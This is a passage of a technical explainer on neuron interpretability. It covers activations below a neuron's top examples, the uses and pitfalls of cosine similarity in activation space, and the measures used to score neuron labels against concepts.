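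Inputs that activate a neuron less strongly can also differ in kind from its top inputs. Channel 136 in layer 4 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A description based only on the top images would include the snow but miss the dog-like animals. Channel 140 responds to birds across its whole activation range, but the types of bird change with the activation.

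To cover the whole range, Oikarinen and Weng describe each channel as a weighted sum of concepts, which they call a linear explanation. They first estimate the probability that each concept is present in each image, using either human labels or a model trained on images and captions. They then fit weights that predict the channel's activation on all training images, and reduce the result to at most ten concepts. The predicted activation is

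s(x) = w₁P(concept 1 | x) + w₂P(concept 2 | x) + …

For the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations on new images, compared with 0.19 for the best of the older methods. But when the researchers replaced the real activations with the predicted ones, the network's loss was only about 7% closer to its original values than when they used the channel's mean. They suspect that many neurons have no short description.

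### The same unit on different datasets

A neuron's strongest inputs depend on the dataset, so a label based on them can mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows this with unit 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. The unit's top sentences from any one of three datasets would justify a confident label, but the labels would differ. On questions from the website Quora, the top sentences are questions about the meaning of songs. On one set of sentences from Wikipedia, they describe historical events and begin with a date. On sentences from novels, they describe characters taking objects out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

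The researchers examined 25 units, 33 random directions and, for comparison, 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern for 80% of the units, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. Units had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the study's four datasets.

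Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different region in each dataset. Second, sentences close together in this space tend to have similar meanings, so the top ten sentences often resemble each other whether or not the direction represents anything. Third, some annotators see patterns much more readily than others. The most generous annotator recorded an average of 1.6 patterns per direction, and the strictest recorded 0.56.

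How strongly a unit's top sentences activate it also depends on the dataset. Between pairs of datasets, the ranges of a unit's top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all of the top ten sentences from one dataset activated the unit less than any of the top ten from the other. A researcher who uses the weaker dataset is therefore describing the middle of the unit's range while believing it is the top.

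It is less clear how far the result extends to MLP neurons, because the units in this study are coordinates of BERT's 768-dimensional output vector for a sentence. The coordinates of a residual stream have no special status, so it isn't surprising that these units behaved like random directions. The study also found some meaning that held across datasets. For 1.9% of unit-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common along the unit's range in all four datasets, which is rare but well above chance.

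Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a label on a second dataset. Wilam objects to using ordinary samples of text at all. In code that contains a loop, for instance, the names, numbers and depth of nesting vary along with the loop, and a neuron may respond to any of them. Wilam's design therefore uses one set of inputs with the Python element in its proper role, a second with the same token in another role, and a third of ordinary code. If a neuron responds equally to the first two sets, it is responding to the token rather than the construct.

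### Predicting responses below the top

If a description captures what a unit does, people should be able to use it to predict the unit's response to less extreme inputs. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with two of their nine models, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images. They kept the same example images but asked people about less extreme photographs, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and continued to fall at the lower ones. With synthesised examples, it was already close to chance at the 99th percentile.

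An input at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of other inputs do, so people were already struggling well within what most researchers would call the top. The units that were easiest at first didn't reliably stay easy. The activations formed a single smooth distribution with no separate hump at the top, which weakens the possible objection that moderate activations belong to a separate behaviour the examples were never meant to cover. However, the content can change without any visible gap, as it does in channel 136.

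*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024, revised in March 2026) found that even the 80% figure may be partly due to a shortcut. Participants can often answer correctly by noticing that the weak examples all show, say, monkeys and choosing the photograph without one. To prevent this, the researchers matched the categories of the weak examples to those of the strong ones.

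They mainly compared neurons with directions from a learned dictionary, with 481 participants in all. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most strongly and decomposed the layer's activations on those images into ten non-negative directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. With matched categories, participants were right 85.1% of the time for these directions and 76.2% for neurons in ResNet-50. In VGG16, an older network, the figures were 81.5% and 77.1%. The advantage of the directions grew in deeper layers.

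### When the strongest inputs are enough

Top examples do have advantages. In the last block of ResNet-50, an image among the 15 strongest has nearly 11 times the impact of an average image, compared with less than twice the impact in the first layer. If a researcher has time to look at only 15 images, the 15 strongest are a sensible choice for a late layer.

Labels based on strong activations, even if incomplete, have also led to correct predictions about what a unit does to the output. Feucht and Bau describe a scene classifier whose units researchers labelled by the image regions that activated them most. Removing a single "snow" unit lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%. In a network that generates pictures of churches, removing twenty "tree" units erased more than half of the tree pixels.

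A stronger defence of top examples is that the problem lies with neurons. A sparse unit, such as an SAE feature, has less activity below its strongest activations, so a description based on top examples misses less. Oikarinen and Weng themselves hope that SAE features will be easier to explain. The results of Colin and colleagues are consistent with this view, but they fitted their directions to a neuron's strongest images and drew the strong examples from the top 150 images. Their experiments therefore don't show whether people can predict a direction's moderate activations.

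Sparsity alone does not guarantee that a unit is easy to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues found no link between how sparsely a unit fires and how well people understand it, although they studied ordinary vision units rather than SAE features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats an SAE feature as the region of inputs on which it is active, and notes that this region can cover several unrelated concepts. It proposes using combinations of features as the unit of meaning, since the overlap of several regions can be narrower than any one of them. Even for SAE features, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* proposes guidelines for descriptions that hold in a broader set of contexts.

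Studies of activation ranges disagree about whether a neuron's highest activations are its most consistent. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports that tokens in the higher segments of a neuron's range belong more consistently to one category, although consistency is low overall. The comparison of transcoder features with neurons in Gemma 3 4B, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. But *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports a counterexample from a Llama model's responses to news stories. Among science and technology stories, those that gave neuron 1525 an average activation used core technical vocabulary, while those near the upper end mixed technology with business, so the strongest examples would have shown less clearly what the neuron responds to.

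Several researchers have therefore tried to describe more of a neuron's activation range. A 2023 method that Oikarinen and Weng discuss divides the range into five parts and describes each separately. The resulting description is more complete, but its 15 concepts per neuron make it hard to read. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) uses directions through a whole layer and generates images at regular steps along each one. Along one direction in the first layer of an image classifier, vertical edges get closer together, a change that a single image of the strongest response could not show. Researchers can also choose examples by how much the neuron contributed to the output rather than by how strongly it fired.

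The relevant part of a unit's activation range depends on the purpose of the description. Top examples are often adequate for learning what a unit detects most clearly, especially for sparse units and late layers. They can be the wrong examples for interpreting a unit that ranks high on one particular input. Choi and colleagues observed that neurons with high attribution scores can have activations outside the top percentile, where their descriptions may not apply. A researcher can instead look up the unit's activation on that input and collect other inputs with about the same activation, preferably from more than one dataset. For channel 136 at a moderate activation, this search would find dogs, even though the channel's top examples show snow.

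## Cosine similarity between an input and a direction

A neuron's activation depends on the length of its weight vector, the length of the input vector and how closely their directions match. Cosine similarity measures only the match in direction, so it can show whether an input resembles a pattern but can be a poor guide to how strongly the neuron responds.

### Splitting the dot product

Before the nonlinearity, a neuron with weights w and bias b has the value

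z = w·x + b = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(w, x) + b

This value is the neuron's pre-activation. The second form is the definition of cosine similarity multiplied through by the two lengths. In the small network, neuron B has the highest cosine with x = (3, 4) because its weights, (0.6, 0.8), are x divided by 5. It still has the lowest activation because its weight vector is the shortest, and that vector would have to be more than four times as long for B to exceed A's activation. The length of x doesn't affect this ranking because it is the same for all three neurons, but it matters when we compare several inputs on one neuron. The input (12, 0) has a cosine of only 0.6 with B but gives an activation of 7.2, more than the 5 from (3, 4), whose cosine with B is 1.

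A bias changes how high the cosine must be for the neuron to fire. A ReLU neuron fires when cos(w, x) is greater than −b / (‖w‖ ‖x‖). If B had a bias of −4.5, an input of length 5 would need a cosine above 0.9, so an input of that length with a cosine of 0.85 would not activate B even though its cosine is high.

In a gated MLP, no single cosine predicts the response, because the neuron has two input vectors. Its activation is

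silu(‖g‖ ‖x‖ cos(g, x)) · ‖p‖ ‖x‖ cos(p, x)

where g and p are the gate and up weights. Take g = (1, 0, 0) and p = (0, 1, 0). The inputs (3, 4, 0) and (3, −4, 0) have the same length and the same cosine with g, but activations of 11.4 and −11.4. The sum g + p, which approximates the direction of strong positive responses, isn't enough either. The inputs (5, 0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 3.54) both have length 5 and a cosine of 0.707 with the sum, but the first gives an activation of 0 and the second 5.8. A researcher who wants to describe such a neuron by angles needs both cosines. Input length also matters more here, since the activation grows roughly with the square of the length once the gate sum is large and positive.

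### Where directions come from

The most direct choice of direction is a neuron's input weights, which we compare with the vector that enters the neuron's layer. Using the output weights would instead measure whether the stream already contains what the neuron adds to it.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, explain that a neuron is also a direction in its layer's output space, where it is one of the axes. An input's cosines with these axes rank the neurons in the same order as their activations, because each cosine is the activation divided by the length of the activation vector. The small network's activation vector is (20, 5, 8), with length 22.1, so its cosines with the three axes are 0.90, 0.23 and 0.36. Directions between the axes can be more informative. Klindt and colleagues grouped the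 activations of an image network's early layer into clusters by cosine similarity and used the clusters as directions. These directions scored higher than single neurons on an automatic measure of how much the five images that most strongly activate a unit resemble each other.

An SAE feature has two vectors. The encoder vector contains the weights that determine the feature's activation, like a neuron's input weights. The decoder vector is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. The two need not be parallel, so an input can have high cosine similarity with the decoder vector even when the feature's activation is zero.

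Researchers can also build a direction for a concept from examples. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, took 150 pairs of sentences that differ only in negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They recorded the residual stream at one layer and token position, subtracted the positive sentence's activation from the negative sentence's in each pair, and averaged the differences. Adding this vector to the stream while Gemma-3-4B translated a sentence inserted a negation, and subtracting it removed one. Both worked in at least 83% of cases in each of four languages. Researchers should compare an input with such a direction at the layer and position used to build it, because the activation at another token may encode information quite differently.

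The other common method is a linear probe, a classifier trained to separate activations with the concept from activations without it. Its direction is the vector perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) call this a concept activation vector in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To check what their vectors represented, they sorted new images by cosine similarity to them. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes.

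A difference of means and a probe can point in different directions for the same concept. Suppose the difference of means between two classes is (1, 1), and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 10 in the second. The best linear classifier divides each coordinate of that difference by its noise variance, which gives (1, 0.01). The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.71. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that these are different kinds of object, even though software stores both as a list of numbers. A difference is a movement within the activation space, while a probe is a rule that maps an activation to a number, and the two change in opposite ways when the coordinates are rescaled.

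### Comparing units with each other

Neuronpedia's feature pages, such as the one for a Gemma 3 27B feature labelled "maximizing or maximum values", include a panel headed "Top Features by Cosine Similarity". The panel compares features with one another, so it doesn't depend on the input text. Similar units often fire together, but not always. In the small network, B and C have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but on the input (4, 0) B has an activation of 2.4 and C has an activation of 0.

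Cosine similarity can also compare two inputs with respect to one neuron. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, studied why some neurons in the macaque brain that respond most strongly to bodies also respond to certain objects. They modelled each neuron as a weighted sum of an image network's activations. Before taking the cosine between two images, they multiplied each image's activations by the neuron's corresponding weights, so that only the coordinates relevant to that neuron counted. This let them find the body image most similar to a given object in the features that drove the neuron.

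### From similarity to sensitivity

None of these comparisons involves the network's output. Kim and colleagues connected concept directions to the output with a method called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). Let f(x) be a layer's activations, h the function that turns those activations into the score for a class, and v a concept vector of length 1. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the directional derivative

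S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

S(x) is the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move along v. The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images for which S(x) is positive. If the TCAV score for "zebra" and "striped" is 0.9, a small step in the striped direction would raise the zebra class score for 90% of zebra images.

We can do the same with the small network by treating its input as the layer. At x = (3, 4), the gradient of the output is 0.1×(4, 2) + 0.2×(0.6, 0.8) + 1.5×(0, 2) = (0.52, 3.36). A concept along (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with x and a sensitivity of 0.52, while one along (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.8 and a sensitivity of 3.36. The cosines are fairly close, but the output is more than six times as sensitive to the second concept, mostly because of neuron C.

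Even a random set of pictures yields a concept vector. To guard against meaningless concepts, Kim and colleagues retrain the vector many times, typically 500, against different random images, and keep the concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. The score still ignores how large each sensitivity is, so a class that depends very slightly on a concept in every picture gets the maximum score of 1.

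TCAV is a step from similarity towards attribution. Its derivative measures how the model's output would change if the picture contained slightly more of the concept, not how much the concept already there contributed. The usual way to estimate that contribution is to multiply the derivative by the amount of the concept present.

### When to discard length

Most transformers normalise the residual stream before each block. The common version, RMSNorm, rescales the vector to a fixed length (√d for a stream with d dimensions) and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant called a gain. Doubling the stream vector therefore has almost no effect on the next block's input. Ignoring the vector's length is right in this setting, and a raw dot product could mislead by favouring tokens with long vectors.

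However, the normalisation doesn't remove differences in the length of neurons' weight vectors. A neuron with a long weight vector still responds more than one with a short weight vector at the same angle, so cosine similarity remains a poor way to rank neurons by their response.

Length also matters wherever no normalisation follows. The inputs (0.3, 0.4) and (3, 4) have the same cosine with every direction, but the small network's output is 1.5 for the first and 15 for the second. A transformer multiplies its MLP activations by the output weights without normalising them first, and the size of an SAE feature's activation is meant to measure how strongly the feature is present. In these cases, the dot product or the projection onto a unit-length direction is the better measure. For example, "We Found An Neuron in GPT-2" used the dot product to trace the model's choice of the word "an" to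 a single neuron.

It is easy to switch between a vector and its direction without noticing. Yao and colleagues discuss an earlier study of how chat models refuse requests, in which the researchers computed one vector and used it in two experiments. In the first, they added the vector to the activations, so its length affected the result. In the second, they scaled it to length 1 and removed that direction from the activations. Both experiments worked, but only the second is evidence about the direction alone.

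### A shared mean and a few huge coordinates

The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If we add (10, 10) to both, they become (11, 10) and (10, 11), and their cosine rises to 0.995. Language model activations often contain a large shared component like this, which gives unrelated tokens a high cosine similarity. Researchers call a space with this property anisotropic.

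Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens in four language models. It was 0.885 in the last layer of GPT-2 and 0.981 in layer 11 of XLNet, compared with about 0.1 in two older sets of word vectors. To find the cause, they wrote the cosine of two vectors u and v as a sum with one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). Three of GPT-2's 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of the average cosine in its last layer. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for at least 99%.

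This is because the dominant coordinate is much larger than the others. In XLNet's last layer, it has a mean of 180, while the others have a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. It therefore adds about 32,400 to a typical vector's squared length, and the other 767 coordinates together add about 460.

These coordinates also varied, so they affected the order of the cosines, whereas a constant coordinate would have raised them all and left their order mostly intact. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the cosines over the remaining 767 explained only 3% of the variance in the original ones, so ranking by cosine was in effect ranking by one coordinate. Yet in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, setting the dominant coordinates to zero hardly changed the models' predictions. The coordinates tracked, in large part, whether a token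 was a full stop or came first in the text.

The problem is even more extreme in larger models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a handful of residual stream values thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, and the median is 0.2. The large values in this model barely depend on the text, and they always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

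The cosine is almost useless on such a token. The two largest values alone give the vector a length of nearly 3,000. If a concept adds a component of length 10 in some other direction, the vector's cosine with that direction is about 0.003, compared with 0.4 if the vector had an ordinary length of 25. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the affected token's vector keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and through the later layers. Its cosine with any fixed direction would then be about the same for every text.

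Massive activations are essential to the model, unlike the dominant coordinates in GPT-2 and XLNet. LLaMA2-7B stopped working when Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero, but its performance stayed the same when they set the four to their average values. The model therefore needs these values to be present but does not use their variation. Depth may partly explain the difference from the earlier result, since Sun and colleagues intervened in layer 2, where the massive activations first appear, while Timkey and van Schijndel intervened in the last four layers.

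The problem varies a lot between models. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that one coordinate in the input to a particular MLP block triggers these massive activations when its value is extreme enough. Attempts to prevent them by changing the architecture have had mixed results. Sun and colleagues found that models trained with extra constant terms in their attention blocks didn't develop massive activations. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), two small models had a separate, protected channel for the answer, but massive activations reappeared inside it.

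### The choice of coordinates

Cosine similarity also depends on the coordinates in which a model stores its vectors. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of every input to the small network by 10 and divide each neuron's first weight by 10. The activations stay at 20, 5 and 8, and the output doesn't change. But the input is now (30, 4), and the cosines of A, B and C fall to 0.32, 0.21 and 0.13, so A now ranks first instead of B.

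Measuring the angle between two vectors requires an inner product, a rule for multiplying them to get a number. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2023) argues that the ordinary dot product isn't clearly the right one. A language model's predictions depend on the dot products between its final vector for the text, λ, and a vector γ for each token in the vocabulary. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves these dot products, and therefore the predicted probabilities, unchanged (*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, 2026), but it generally changes the angle between two token vectors.

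Park and colleagues propose an inner product meant to put concepts that can vary independently, such as male–female and English–French, at right angles. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives the formula as uᵀMv, where M is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the token vectors, so directions in which those vectors vary a lot count for less. Because this definition relies on the output vocabulary, the case for using it is strongest at the last layer.

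Training can also leave the coordinates arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves this for linear models that recommend items to users. The model's predictions depend on a product of two matrices, ABᵀ. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹, where D is an invertible diagonal matrix, changes the cosines but not the product, so a common training objective has the same value for both versions. In one special case, a valid choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items zero. A second objective, which penalises the size of each matrix separately, gives unique cosines, but Steck and colleagues point out that these aren't necessarily the best ones.

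The proof covers only linear models, but a transformer allows the same rescaling between a normalisation layer and the next block. We can multiply one of the layer's gains by 10 and divide the corresponding weights in the block by 10 without changing the model's output. The cosine between those weights and the block's input therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of how to divide the scale between gains and weights. We can remove this dependence by multiplying the gains into the weights and taking the cosine with the normalised vector before the gains are applied.

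Cosines in the stream itself are less ambiguous, because a general change of coordinates would alter the length that the normalisation divides by, and so change the model's output. Rotations don't change the output, but they don't change cosines either. Yao and colleagues contrast this with the query and key vectors inside an attention block, which standard attention multiplies together without normalising. Any invertible change to the queries can be undone in the keys, so angles between two queries have no fixed meaning. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) similarly replies to Steck and colleagues that the ambiguity disappears if training forces the vectors to have length 1, though not if they are only scaled to length 1 afterwards.

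### Correcting the cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections by checking how well the resulting cosines between words matched people's similarity ratings. Standardisation, which replaces each coordinate with its z-score, worked best. It improved the match in nearly every layer, but not in the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary too much. Removing the seven directions of greatest variance worked in most layers, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Replacing each coordinate with its rank within the vector helped in every layer, though often less than standardisation. After correction, the late layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, so their apparent decline was caused by the uncorrected measure.

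When researchers standardise an input, they must also adjust the direction, and the adjustment depends on the kind of direction. If μ and σ hold the means and standard deviations and z is the standardised input, then w·x = w·μ + (σ ⊙ w)·z, where ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. They must therefore multiply a neuron's weights or a probe by σ, but divide a difference of means by σ, because it is made of activations, which standardising divides by σ. Yao and colleagues draw this distinction. Using the wrong rule can give a wrong answer without any visible error.

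Nguyen and colleagues provide a recent test of the simplest correction, which is to set the dominant coordinate to zero. They computed negation directions from English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences and took the average cosine between languages:

| Model | Share of squared length in the largest coordinate | Raw cosine | Cosine without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.2–52.7% | 0.540 | 0.642 |
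| Gemma-3-4B | 85.5–92.6% | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.9–93.2% | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.1–3.8% | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0–1.3% | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1–1.9% | 0.658 | 0.657 |

Removing one coordinate from the negation directions makes the cosines between languages nearly the same in all six models. With the coordinate included, the two larger Gemma models appear to represent negation almost identically in all four languages, and the smallest appears to do so much less. Removing it raises the cosine in Gemma-3-1B because the coordinate is large in some languages and small in others, so it adds length to the directions without making them more similar. Removing it from the Gemma directions changed their success at inserting or removing negation by less than one percentage point on average, so the coordinate that produced a cosine of 0.96 had almost nothing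 to do with negation.

These tests compare activations or directions with each other, but the same coordinates also affect the cosine between an input and a direction. A quick check is to compute each coordinate's term in the sum and see whether one or two terms make up most of the total.

### How high a cosine is by chance

In two dimensions, half of all random directions have a cosine with x above 0.707 or below −0.707, so the values in the small network are unremarkable. In d dimensions, the cosine between random vectors has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above zero.

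A small cosine can also have a sizeable effect. After normalisation, ignoring the gains, the input has length 64, so a neuron with a weight vector of length 1 and a cosine of 0.1 has a pre-activation of 6.4.

When a search covers many units, a higher cosine is needed to rule out chance. The largest of N random cosines in d dimensions is about √(2 ln N / d), a slight overestimate. For the 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, this is roughly 0.08, so a neuron that tops the list with a cosine of 0.07 may be no better a match than the best of that many random vectors. Nearly perpendicular directions are also weak evidence that two concepts are independent, because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

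The formula assumes that at least one of the vectors is random. Nguyen and colleagues made random vectors as a control, and none had a cosine with a negation direction above 0.06 in absolute value. Real weights and activations may both be concentrated in the same few directions, and unrelated pairs can then have much higher cosines. In GPT-2's last layer, the raw cosine between randomly chosen tokens averages 0.885, so a value of 0.8 is below average. A safer reference is the distribution of cosines between the same direction and a large sample of ordinary inputs, after the same corrections. For a direction built from examples, a researcher can also build other directions from randomly chosen examples, as Kim and colleagues do, and check how often these score as high.

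## Scoring a neuron against a concept across many inputs

Researchers also use cosine similarity to test a label such as "snow" against a neuron's behaviour on a whole dataset. One vector, a = (a₁, …, aₙ), lists the neuron's activations on n inputs. A second vector, c = (c₁, …, cₙ), has a 1 for each of the same inputs where the concept is present and a 0 where it is absent. Each coordinate stands for an input instead of a dimension of the activation space.

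On the small network's four-token text, neuron C has the activation vector (0, 8, 0, 0). The concept "second coordinate above zero" has the vector (0, 1, 0, 0), because only the second token, (3, 4), fits it. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 1, so the concept describes C perfectly on this text.

Cosine is only one way to compare the two vectors. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) fitted the evaluations from 19 earlier studies into this scheme, which they call NeuronEval, and tested 18 formulas for the comparison.

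### The main formulas

Some formulas need yes-or-no values, so the researcher picks a threshold, such as the cutoff for the top 5% of the neuron's activations, and counts the neuron as active above it. In the table, "active" is the number of inputs that activate the neuron, "concept" is the number that contain the concept, and "both" is the number that do both. μ is a mean and σ is a standard deviation.

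| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Recall | both / active |
| Precision | both / concept |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | both / (active + concept − both) |
| F1 | 2 × both / (active + concept) |
| Mean activation difference | mean of a where c = 1, minus mean of a where c = 0 |
| Pearson correlation | Σ(aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (n σₐ σ_c) |
| Cosine similarity | Σ aᵢcᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖c‖) |

Recall is the share of activating inputs that contain the concept, and precision is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron. Some papers swap the two names because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, whereas the definitions here treat the concept as a predictor of the neuron's activation. F1 combines precision and recall and always ranks concepts in the same order as IoU.

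The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is useful when the concept values are probabilities. The researcher gradually lowers the probability at which an input counts as containing the concept, computes precision and recall at each step, and measures the area under the resulting curve. The area is 1 if every input that activates the neuron has a higher concept probability than every input that doesn't.

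Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the differences with a neuron that fires only on pets. The dataset has six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three. They compare recall, precision and IoU, and we can compute the other measures from the same pictures:

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Mean difference | Correlation | Cosine |
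|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | undefined | undefined | 0.71 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", so it can't detect a label that is too broad. Precision gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores, so it can't detect a label that is too narrow. The mean difference and the correlation are undefined for "animal" because every picture contains an animal.

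Both mistakes are common. If a neuron fires only on skiers, the images that activate it most may all contain snow, but "snow" would be too broad a label. The label "cat" would be too narrow for the cat-and-car neuron.

Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) was an early automatic method for labelling neurons. It used IoU with a dataset called Broden, which has concept labels for individual pixels, so the two vectors have one entry per pixel. A later method, Compositional Explanations, searches for combinations such as "cat OR dog" to describe neurons with several meanings. Both methods can only use concepts that someone has already labelled.

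Human evaluations have usually been simpler, with raters judging whether a label fits the images that activate a neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, because inputs outside the top group never affect the score.

### Testing the measures

To test the measures, Oikarinen and colleagues altered each neuron's correct concept in two ways. The missing-labels test removes each positive label with probability 0.5, so the concept becomes too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels about doubles, so the concept becomes too broad. A good measure should give the altered concept a lower score. The researchers recorded the share of neurons for which the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

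They ran both tests on real neurons in eight settings, which covered image classifiers, detectors of bird features and GPT-2 models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept exactly. To pass, a measure had to detect the change for more than 90% of neurons on average, in both tests and for both real and simulated neurons. Only correlation, cosine, AUPRC, F1 and IoU passed. The table gives the results for real neurons, and its last column gives the scores from a separate test on neurons with known concepts.

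| Measure | Missing labels detected | Extra labels detected | Score on known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.41% | 99.92% | 0.8765 |
| Cosine | 99.45% | 99.26% | 0.8666 |
| AUPRC | 95.61% | 99.46% | 0.8406 |
| F1 | 93.68% | 99.82% | 0.8140 |
| IoU | 93.62% | 99.81% | 0.8140 |
| Precision | 45.73% | 99.81% | 0.8039 |
| Accuracy | 23.79% | 70.37% | 0.7215 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.81% | 99.34% | 0.6952 |
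| Recall | 98.66% | 0% | 0.6722 |
| Correlation, half from top inputs | 87.83% | 60.26% | 0.6606 |

Recall scores 0% on the extra-labels test because adding labels can't reduce the share of activating inputs that are labeled. A study that shows raters only the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly therefore can't detect a label that is too broad, no matter how many raters it uses.

Precision and the mean activation difference have the opposite weakness. A random half of the inputs with a concept activates the neuron about as often and as strongly as the full set does. Removing the other half therefore barely changes either score, and is about as likely to raise it as to lower it.

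This matters for studies that generate pictures of a concept and compare the neuron's activations on them with those on ordinary pictures. Some of the ordinary pictures also contain the concept, so the labels are incomplete. These studies tend to use measures such as the mean activation difference, which tolerate missing labels but for the same reason can't detect a label that is too narrow.

Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron and the concept agree, fails because most concepts are rare. Suppose a concept is present in one input in 10,000 and the neuron matches it exactly. If we then wrongly label an equal number of other inputs as containing the concept, accuracy only falls from 1 to 0.9999, while F1 falls to 0.67 and correlation to about 0.71. This difference is especially important for SAE features, many of which fire very rarely.

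Even correlation fails if the researcher chooses the inputs badly. To save money, Bills and colleagues scored descriptions on a mixture of strongly activating and random inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 of each. If the concept is present in 1% of inputs, the extra-labels test adds wrong labels to another 1%. The chance that 25 random inputs include at least one wrongly labelled input is then about 22%. In the simulation, the score fell in 22.6% of trials. Choi and colleagues' description scores also relied mostly on top excerpts, so they probably have the same bias towards broad labels.

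The tests have limitations. The pass mark applies to averages, and in the last layer of one scene classifier, F1 and IoU detected missing labels for only 57% of neurons. For hidden layers, the researchers defined the correct concept as the one with the highest IoU, which makes it easier for IoU to pass. The tests remove and add labels at random, although real subcategories and broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, gave similar results on an image classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable measure.

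The test on known concepts checks more directly whether a measure can find the right label. The researchers took neurons whose meaning they knew, such as the output neuron for an image class, and scored every neuron against every candidate concept. They then used AUPRC again, this time to evaluate how well each measure ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. A score of 1 means that every correct pair came first. Across ten settings, correlation had the highest average, 0.8765, followed by cosine similarity at 0.8666.

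Recall did well until broad concepts were added to the candidates. On an image classifier with 1,000 classes, it scored 0.9989. When the researchers added 400 broader categories, along with neurons to represent them, recall's score fell to 0.0832, while correlation's fell only from 0.9998 to 0.9399. But most neurons in this test were trained to represent a single concept, so the exact ranking of the measures may not hold for hidden neurons that represent several concepts.

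### How a constant breaks cosine

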